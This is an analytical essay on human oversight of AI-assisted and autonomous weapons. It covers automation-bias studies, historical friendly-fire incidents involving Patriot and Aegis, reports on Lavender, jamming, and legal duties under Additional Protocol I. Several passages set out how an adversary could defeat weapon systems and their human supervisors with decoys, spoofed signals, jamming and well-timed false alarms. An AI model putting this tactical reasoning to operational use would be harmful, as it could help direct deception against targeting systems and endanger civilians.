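Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people reject correct AI advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a serious problem for any force that relies on human approval. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.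 A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports the experiments most like real targeting. They built a replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will approve a machine's recommendations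 without scrutiny, but he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The study is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about whether they can detect deception, because being reluctant to approve strikes is different from being able to tell false recommendations from true ones. An officer who turns down a third of the machine's proposals at random will stop a third of the deceptions and lose a third of the real targets. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference between human and machine sources. The researchers think such detail encourages more careful evaluation. It may, but if the detail comes from the sensor the enemy has deceived, it could also make a false target more convincing.

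Other experiments have had mixed results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a task designed to leave them uncertain. When a robot adviser disagreed at random, participants reversed their identifications. But Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found that software labels on a screen had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simulated battles. The scenes were fairly simple, and participants were confident in what they saw for themselves. The same team warned, in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices battlefield*, against concluding that such labels will have no effect in real combat.

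These results are compatible if people defer to a machine mainly when their own evidence is poor. The cadets could check the aircraft's features and usually kept their answers, whereas Holbrook's participants were unsure and changed theirs. But skilled radiologists with a clear image still made mistakes when given bad advice, so good evidence doesn't always protect people.

People also trust a machine more when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Cadets in their own study switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. An enemy can exploit this by saving its best deception until the weapon has been right for months. No experiment described here tested that, because the wrong advice came at random or on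 a schedule set by researchers, not from an opponent who chose the cases most likely to fool both the machine and the person.

The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a military operator may work through a night. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, automatic cues did not improve the performance of alert participants, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

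### Stanislav Petrov and the USS *Vincennes*

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when sunlight on clouds caused the computer to report the launch of an American missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported this one as a false alarm.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, although missiles would have taken some minutes more to come within their range. He also said he had been far from certain. His case shows a person using knowledge the machine lacked, and people often cite it as proof that a human should stay in the loop. But his main reason for doubt was that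 the warning showed so few missiles. A false warning of several hundred would have matched the attack he expected.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian boats. A crewman linked the airliner to a military identification code and reported it as an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but others then reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner's takeoff.

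The US Navy's investigators compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system. The data showed an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. The investigators concluded that under stress, crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification, which they present as a case of algorithm aversion. The inquiry's findings support the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the aircraft's height and code correctly, but people had to interpret them, and the crew misread or misreported what their consoles showed.

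Petrov was right to doubt the machine in 1983, while the *Vincennes* crew made the wrong decision in 1988 despite having accurate data. Neither always believing the machine nor never believing it would have worked in both cases. Petrov and the crew each judged the signal partly by what they expected an attack to look like, which made Petrov sceptical and the crew more certain.

Nobody was trying to deceive either crew. An enemy trying to do so would look for a false signal that confirmed what the crew already feared, and would send it when they had little time to check.

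### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known reports of hurried approval concern Lavender, the Israeli software that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. Lavender only recommends targets, but an officer who acts on a recommendation is in much the same position as one who approves a target selected by an autonomous weapon.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. Abraham wrote that they did this even though an internal check had found that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were not militants.

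The Israeli military disputed this, telling the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. An article in *JUSTICE*, a law journal, also says that the military has procedures to promote critical use of such systems. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds are probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

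Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each target and what they looked at. Abraham's account comes from several people who say they took part, but they are anonymous and may have described only some units or some weeks. The military's reply describes what its rules required but not how long the examinations took. *Black Box Warfare* doesn't settle the dispute either. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted the paper's mention of the 20-second reports and asked whether personnel might have behaved differently because researchers were studying them.

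If the reports are accurate, what an officer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. Confirming that a target is a man will expose an error if Lavender has marked a woman, but not if it has marked the wrong man. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people who were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Someone could deliberately pass on a phone to misdirect the software, and the check would not reveal it. Twenty seconds might be enough if the officer already has good independent evidence on the screen, but rereading the evidence behind the score might add very little, even over an hour.

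Commanders may not have known whether their evidence came from independent sources. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how analysts had derived the intelligence. If two matching reports may both come from the same software, a commander can't treat one as confirmation of the other.

*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* points out that legal writing on the problem has concentrated on operators, particularly their available time and their biases. Their workload also depends on how fast the software produces targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. With the same number of reviewers, each target would get less than a hundredth of the attention it had before. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive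 Enhancement* describes a similar problem for a fighter pilot, who has to approve a list of targets from an accompanying drone and might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can catch a system's errors only if the errors are detectable, the person can recognise them, and intervening works. Otherwise, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An officer given 20 seconds and a score to decide whether to approve an attack would be in that position.

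### When the weapon loses its link

Human approval also requires a communications link. The weapon has to send a picture or other data to an operator, who has to examine it and get an approval back to the weapon before the target moves or the weapon runs out of fuel. An enemy can block the approval by jamming the link, even if encryption prevents them from forging it.

A weapon that always waits for human approval is useless wherever jamming cuts its link to the operator. Suppose a force sends 100 drones against real targets and jamming cuts off 70 before anyone can approve their attacks. If those 70 hold fire, the force loses most of its attacks without the enemy shooting anything down. If they can finish without approval, it may recover many of those attacks. This gives armies under heavy jamming a strong reason to buy weapons that don't need a link in the final stage of an attack, and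 it explains much of the demand for "last mile" guidance in Ukraine.

Those recovered attacks go ahead without human review. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 deceptions fooled the machine, and an operator with separate evidence approved two of them. If jamming cuts the link in 70 percent of cases and the weapon then attacks alone, on average three of the 10 reach the operator, who approves one in five, or 0.6, and the other seven go ahead unreviewed. About 7.6 deceptions succeed, nearly as many as with the operator who saw only the machine's picture and label. An enemy could raise that number by concentrating its jammers around its decoys, which would leave more of the mistaken attacks unreviewed.

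With last-mile guidance, an operator can still approve the target before the drone flies into the jamming. But the operator must decide from farther away, where a dummy is harder to recognise, and can't call off the attack if a bus then pulls up beside the target.

In short-range attacks, a force can keep human approval under jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable instead of making them autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind such a cable behind them. It carries video and commands without a radio signal to jam, so the pilot has a clear picture almost until impact and can still turn the drone away. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission.

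## Human supervision with the power to stop an attack

When a human is on the loop, an attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it, whereas a human in the loop has to approve it first. To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and act before weapon release. An enemy's false signal can therefore succeed without convincing the supervisor, because a few seconds of indecision may be enough to miss the chance to intervene.

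### A time budget

In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, a little slower than sound. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. The ship's computer needs 10 seconds of radar echoes to form a track (an estimate of the object's path), and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. The time left for a person is:

distance / speed − time to form a track − interceptor's flight time

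That gives 50 − 10 − 15 = 25 seconds. If five missiles arrive together and one person considers them in turn, each gets 5 seconds.

A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers the same 15 kilometres in under 17 seconds, which is less time than tracking and interception take together. That leaves no time for a person, and even a fully automatic defence would have to work faster. The radar would have to detect the missile at 45 kilometres to restore the 25 seconds. At that distance, the curve of the earth usually hides a missile flying just above the waves.

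A supervisor may not get the full 25 seconds. If the weapon fires as soon as it has a track, the supervisor has almost no time to object. Designers can make the weapon wait, but every second of delay reduces the chance of firing again if the first shot misses. A person who has to approve the attack faces the same time limit, but if they don't respond in time, the ship doesn't fire, whereas a supervised ship does.

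### Patriot's false targets in 1991

The US Army's Patriot, a truck-mounted system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has worked under both forms of control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), about three operators sit in a control station near the radar. In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies each object, sends it an identification challenge and recommends what to do, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system carries out every step, including firing, but an operator can halt it.

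Early in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired automatically, with no soldier deciding when. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 false targets between 18 and 23 January. The batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at them, depending on the official count. The false targets were stray signals from friendly equipment, including radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars. Some of the signals entered through the open back of the Patriot radar. Engineers changed the software and put makeshift covers on the radars, and the units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

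On 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the area, one battery fired at a false alarm and received credit for the war's first successful interception of an Iraqi Scud missile. The soldiers heard explosions and nothing landed on them, so it looked like a success. Most reports didn't correct the mistake until after the war. A supervisor who learns from results like these will trust the machine more each time it fires at a false alarm.

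### Friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

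The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot had sent an identification challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

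The Patriot crew didn't know that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification check, which the inquiry thought made the accident more likely. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry also criticised Patriot's target profile for anti-radiation missiles, which the designers had based on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The profile was broad enough to fit a fighter descending to land.

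The crew had followed their rules. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and included little about false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the military's summary. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which accepted the identification. Seconds later, a second battery detected the aircraft, also took it for a missile, and judged that it was heading for them. Each report made the people at the other sites "increasingly confident". But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the command centre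 relied on their reports, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The summary doesn't explain how anyone mistook the aircraft for a much faster missile.

Published accounts leave some doubt about which mode the batteries were in. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. It also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. Semi-automatic mode fits the Tornado incident, since the British inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile.

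The F/A-18 case is less clear. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which could mean that the order was only to ready the launchers and an automatic system then fired. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, commanders afterwards barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, so some batteries had probably been using them.

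No enemy sent these false signals. Faulty equipment, a broad target profile and human error were enough.

Mistakes were likely because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, more than 4,500 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that the two shootdowns amounted to about 0.005 percent of those flights but 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. As with alarms about rare counterfeit signals, a large share of the engagements were mistakes even though the error rate per flight was very low.

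John Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for a general worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". He traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Engineers had automated Patriot gradually over 25 years, turning its crews from operators into supervisors. Nobody had worked out which tasks this left for people, or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that information never made it into the crews' training. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army taught them.

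Supervisors also lose skills they rarely use. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Patriot still has an automatic mode, but the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service. Requiring approval would not have saved the Tornado by itself, because the Patriot crew apparently did approve that launch. They also needed a reason to doubt the symbol on their screen and permission to wait.

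*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. Patriot's history supports this only in part. The Army could change the mode and the training without replacing the system, but a radar's range and an interceptor's speed, which determine how long a person has to decide, are much harder to change.

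### The Navy's approach

The US Navy's Aegis, the radar and computer system aboard the *Vincennes*, has modes very similar to Patriot's. In one of them, it fires at anything that meets conditions the crew has set, unless a sailor stops it.

Kahn and colleagues argue in the Georgetown study that the Army and the Navy used similar technology very differently. The Army leaned towards trusting the system, and the Navy towards trusting people. Several sailors help to identify each object, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned sailors that identification equipment could malfunction, but also told them that they had to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get a correct reply. Patriot's software and crew had treated the Tornado's failure to reply in much the same way.

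The study doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. It compares a handful of accidents in different wars, and the one Navy shootdown it includes, of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killed far more people than the two Army ones. A more recent accident also weakens the simple contrast between a trusting Army and a sceptical Navy.

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the carrier's group.

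Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's identification system and Link 16, a network that shares aircraft positions, had been failing for weeks. The people on watch that night believed both were working. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had just taken over from another shift and didn't know about the identification fault, although "multiple data points" should have shown them that the jets were friendly.

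Navy investigators found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). So although the Navy emphasises human judgement, sailors acted on false information when they thought their equipment was working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that the crew did not challenge the decision strongly enough.

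The *Gettysburg*'s captain chose to fire, so a human was in the loop on the ship. The strike group's watch officer was closer to being on the loop, since the ship could continue unless ordered to stop. During the attack, a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, before anyone ordered it to stop.

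People can make the same mistake with little automation involved. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack in March 2026. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles. All six crew members ejected safely.

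### Decoys and repeated false alarms

Decoys can defeat a supervisor without fooling anyone, because the supervisor may never get round to looking at them. Suppose the ship in the earlier example has 25 seconds in which to judge 25 tracks. Five are missiles, 19 are decoys, and one is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The software takes all 25 for missiles. One sailor needs 5 seconds for each track, always judges correctly, and has no way to know which tracks to check first. The sailor therefore checks five at random. If the ship has enough interceptors and waits the full 25 seconds before firing, the average results are:

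| Object | Number present | Attacked with human in the loop | Attacked with human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Decoys | 19 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Friendly aircraft | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a human in the loop, the friendly aircraft is safe, but four missiles get through. With a human on the loop, the ship fires at every missile, but it uses 21 interceptors and has an 80 percent chance of attacking the friendly aircraft. The sailor's judgement is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the ship does about the 20 tracks that nobody has checked.

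Five sailors could check all 25 tracks by dividing them up, and the two forms of control would then give the same result. An enemy could respond by sending more decoys, which may cost less than training more sailors.

Real operators also have to recognise which reports matter while attending to others. Before the *Gettysburg* fired, the strike group had spent hours dealing with drones and missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes the crew's picture of the air as saturated. Faulty equipment made the task harder, but a crew with only one object on its screen would have had more time to discover the fault.

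Repeated false alarms wear people down more slowly. In the 1991 war, the Department of Defense counted at least 60 false warnings of missile attack, in addition to Patriot's false targets. On the first night of the air war, 250 members of an army hospital unit sat in the dark in gas masks for two hours. They later heard that radar had misidentified returning American bombers as Scuds. False warnings became less frequent after eight days, possibly because people had learned to judge the reports better or changed their procedures.

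A supervisor who has stopped nine attacks on harmless objects may stop the tenth too, even if the target is a real missile. After watching a hundred correct attacks, a supervisor may give up checking and fail to stop one on an airliner. Boredom adds to the problem. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour.

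An enemy might therefore send harmless false targets for a week and then a real missile. A person who has to approve each attack can get just as worn down, and may start refusing real targets or approving everything. Approval still has one advantage over supervision, because an operator who has stopped paying attention altogether doesn't authorise anything.

### The same false signal under both forms of control

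In missile defence, a battery with a human in the loop holds fire while its crew hesitates, whereas a battery with a human on the loop fires during that hesitation. In the Tornado case, the inquiry thought a delay would probably have led the software to correct itself. Requiring approval allows more time for the software to correct a false alarm, provided the crew is willing to wait.

Neither form helps if a real missile sends a convincing friendly reply, because there is then no attack to approve or stop.

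The case for supervision is strongest when a missile is very fast and the sea around the ship is empty. A crew with no time to approve an attack can still decide in advance which speeds, heights and directions justify automatic fire. The fastest missiles leave the least time, but they are also the easiest to tell from friendly aircraft. Fighters and airliners often fly at around 250 to 300 metres a second, and very few aircraft fly at 900. A ship could therefore require approval for attacks on slow objects and supervise automatic attacks on fast ones. However, this depends on measuring speed correctly, and the F/A-18 was shot down after being mistaken for a ballistic missile. An enemy who can create false echoes may also be able to fake an object's speed.

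A supervisor who can only stop attacks can't start a mistaken one. That might matter in a case like Iran Air 655, in which people misread accurate data and chose to fire. But most crews can also fire manually, so supervision doesn't remove this risk unless the rules also restrict manual attacks.

Attacks on people usually allow more time. Suppose a drone's software marks a civilian as an armed fighter because he is carrying a long tool, or because an enemy has arranged for him to match the target profile. With a human in the loop, the drone cannot attack until an operator has looked at him and approved the attack. If the operator is unsure, the drone can often wait or look from another angle. With a human on the loop, the drone will attack unless the supervisor notices the mistake and stops it in time. A mistaken killing cannot be undone, whereas the force may find a missed fighter again,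 though he may also escape and kill someone later.

Supporters of supervision can argue that soldiers under attack from many drones or gunmen may not have time to approve every shot, and could die if they had to. This argument is stronger for shooting down drones than for shooting at people, because a person can surrender, be wounded or turn out to be a civilian, and conditions set before the battle can't cover every such case. The argument also doesn't justify automatic attacks when nobody is in immediate danger.

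The difference is larger when the link is jammed. A drone that waits for approval holds fire, but a supervised drone continues because it can no longer receive an order to stop. The human on the loop is then out of the loop, and can't stop an attack on civilians who match the target profile.

Designers can avoid this by making a supervised drone attack only while it keeps receiving a signal from its supervisor. If the signal stops for a few seconds, the drone holds fire. But the enemy can then stop the drone from attacking by jamming the signal, which removes much of the military advantage of supervision over requiring a human to approve attacks. Jamming is less of a problem on a ship, where a cable can connect the crew to the weapon.

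The two forms also differ in who decides on a particular attack. With a human in the loop, a named person approves it. With a human on the loop, somebody activates the weapon and somebody is on watch, but perhaps neither ever considers that target. Few people would object to this when the target is a missile, but many think that someone should decide on each human death, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

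The best argument for human approval assumes that the person approving an attack has independent evidence, enough time to examine it and real freedom to refuse. Without these conditions, recording that person's name means little. Armed forces can often meet them in a planned attack on a person, but not when defending against a missile 17 seconds away.

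## Whether autonomous weapons are required to detect deception

An autonomous weapon can be useful even if it cannot detect deception. Germany's magnetic mines sank many ships in 1939 and 1940, although a pulse of current in a floating cable could set them off. Whether the law of war or a government's own policy requires a weapon to detect deception is a separate question. A lawful weapon can be nearly worthless because cheap decoys exhaust it, and a weapon that is very effective against tanks can be unlawful to use in a city.

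For the force that buys the weapon, detection is largely a matter of price. Suppose a share *d* of the apparent targets are decoys, the weapon can't tell them apart, and each munition costs *c* and always hits. Destroying one real target then costs on average:

*c* / (1 − *d*)

If half the apparent targets are decoys, a force using $20,000 drones spends $40,000 for each real target it hits. A perfect detector would be worth buying only if it added less than $20,000 to the price of each drone. Almost any working detector would pay for itself on a $70 million missile-defence interceptor, but a force with very cheap drones may sensibly decide to hit every apparent target. This calculation leaves out harm to civilians, whose protection is the main purpose of the law.

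### The attacker's duties under Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not civilians, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

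When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Several other states have made similar declarations. On this reading, the duty depends on what a force has available. An army may have to check a target with a surveillance drone if it has one to spare, but it doesn't have to acquire one first.

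Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one. Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method for this review and does not require the state to publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to conduct such reviews regularly.

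The Protocol has 174 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, still requires them to distinguish civilians from military targets, and the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. It is less clear whether customary law also requires states to review new weapons. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

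### From verifying a target to detecting a deception

None of these articles expressly requires an attacker to detect deception. The case for an implied duty starts from Article 57, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target. When a weapon selects its own target, its sensors and software carry out the last part of that verification. If an enemy can forge a match with the target profile, a match is weak evidence of what the target is, so it seems the weapon must be able to recognise a forgery.

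The conclusion is too broad, because most deceptions of a weapon don't endanger civilians. A force wastes money if its missile hits a plywood launcher in an empty field, and it fails to defend its city if its battery holds fire because of a counterfeit friendly reply, but it breaks these rules in neither case. At most, the articles could require a force to detect deceptions that make a weapon target protected people or objects, or that send it somewhere it would harm them.

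The articles also impose duties on people and states, not on weapons. A commander can verify a target by other means or choose conditions in which a mistake would harm no civilians. If a ship's gun fires automatically only at fast, low objects over an empty sea, its crew may have taken every feasible precaution even though the gun can't recognise a false echo. The usual alternatives to detecting deception are a human check or limits on where, for how long and against what types of target the weapon can be used. But some of these safeguards depend on readings that an enemy can falsify.

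| Precaution | What it depends on | Whether a false signal can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on place | The weapon's reading of its own position | Yes, by spoofing, unless the weapon can't physically reach anyone outside the area |
| Limit on time | An internal clock, or the fuel supply | Rarely |
| Limit on target type | The target profile | Yes, if the enemy can forge a match |
| Human check | The operator's evidence and a working link | Sometimes, depending on the evidence |

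A limit on where a weapon can operate is safest when it doesn't rely on navigation. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has fuel for six more minutes when it starts to search. A spoofer could send it at most 10 kilometres away, so the commander has to consider which civilians might be within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. With ten times the fuel, enough for an hour, the drone could go 100 kilometres, and the circle would be a hundred times larger, about 31,400 square kilometres.

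So the reply works at sea, in deserts and against targets that don't resemble anything civilian. It is much weaker in a town where the enemy is known to forge signals and no person can check the target. There, detection may be the only way to verify what the weapon is about to attack. If the force has no adequate detector, Article 57 may well require the commander to use a different weapon or call off the attack, though it doesn't require the force to invent a detector.

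Article 57 imposes a duty to suspend an attack when a mistake "becomes apparent", but does not specify to whom. If no human is supervising the weapon, nobody may ever realize that a target matching a tank's profile is a bus. Read narrowly, the rule would then require nothing, and a force could reduce its duties by arranging to know less. That reading fits badly with the same article's requirement of constant care to spare civilians. Yet the law has never required every munition to be recallable, and armies lawfully use artillery shells, which nobody can call back. A shell at least lands near a place that a person chose no more than a few minutes earlier, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for an hour and choose the place itself. The longer it searches, the stronger the case that a person or program must be able to detect a mistake.

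Critics can also argue from Article 51 that nobody can direct a weapon at a specific military objective if an enemy can redirect it. This is hard to defend as a claim about all autonomous weapons, since few lawyers would conclude that the Exocet is inherently indiscriminate because chaff diverted two of them into the *Atlantic Conveyor*. The argument is more convincing for a weapon that an enemy could mislead most of the time with cheap equipment, because its users would have little control over what it hit.

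A weapons review under Article 36 is the natural place to examine how an autonomous weapon handles deception. Reviewers normally consider how a state expects to use a weapon, not every possible misuse. But expected use in war includes facing enemy deception, so a review that assumed honest signals would leave out the ordinary conditions of combat. Retraining a recognition model can also remove one weakness and introduce another, so a state that reviews only the original version may use a weapon that nobody has properly assessed.

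### When the attacker was honestly deceived

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to destroy houses and roads across Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not do so in strength. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rendulic of other crimes but acquitted him over the destruction in Finnmark. The judges thought he might have been wrong, but found that he could honestly have concluded from the facts as they appeared at the time that the destruction was necessary.

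Lawyers still judge an attacker's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what investigators discovered later. The attacker's belief must be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ruling on the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, said that disproportionate attacks should be judged by the standard of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. An attacker who could easily have checked a target but didn't can't justify the attack by saying they believed the target was military.

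Suppose a drone destroys a civilian lorry that enemy soldiers have altered to match the profile of a missile launcher. If nobody had used this trick before, and the commander had tested the drone and chosen the area with care, the attack was probably a tragic but lawful mistake. Afterwards the force examines the wreck and learns how the deception worked. If the commander sends the same drones back to the same roads the next week with nothing changed, a second such mistake is much harder to excuse. The commander now knows that a match may be a civilian lorry, and can require a second source of evidence or keep the drones away from those roads.

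When the weapon is autonomous, nobody may have believed anything about the lorry. The relevant belief is then the commander's expectation, when activating the weapon, that it would attack only military targets in those conditions. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on test results, warnings and past incidents, so much of the legal judgement concerns decisions made months before the attack. The commander may also have been badly informed. The American Patriot crews of 2003 were not taught in training that tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. They could be honestly and reasonably mistaken even if the organisation that failed to tell them had not taken feasible precautions. Who is responsible for the harm and what the law permits the deceiver to do are separate questions.

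Any modern force would find it hard to claim that it could not foresee deception in general, because armies have used decoys against weapons for more than eighty years and researchers have published adversarial inputs for more than ten. But a particular forgery may still be new, and no commander can foresee every one.

### Directive 3000.09 on spoofing and decoys

The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its policy deals with deception more directly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public text of Directive 3000.09, whose definition of an autonomous weapon many other discussions borrow. The directive defines failure as a loss of function or an inability to perform as intended, and its list of causes includes "jamming, spoofing, decoys" and other enemy actions. Under this definition, a contractor can't argue that a drone fooled by a plywood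 tank worked properly on the grounds that its sensor correctly measured the heater inside.

The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition expressly excludes avoiding all risk by never attacking, and the directive gives no number for an acceptable level. An attack on a dummy probably counts as an unintended engagement, since the term covers force against objects that commanders did not mean to target. A weapon that wrongly holds fire after accepting a counterfeit friendly reply has also failed, but it hasn't carried out an unintended engagement.

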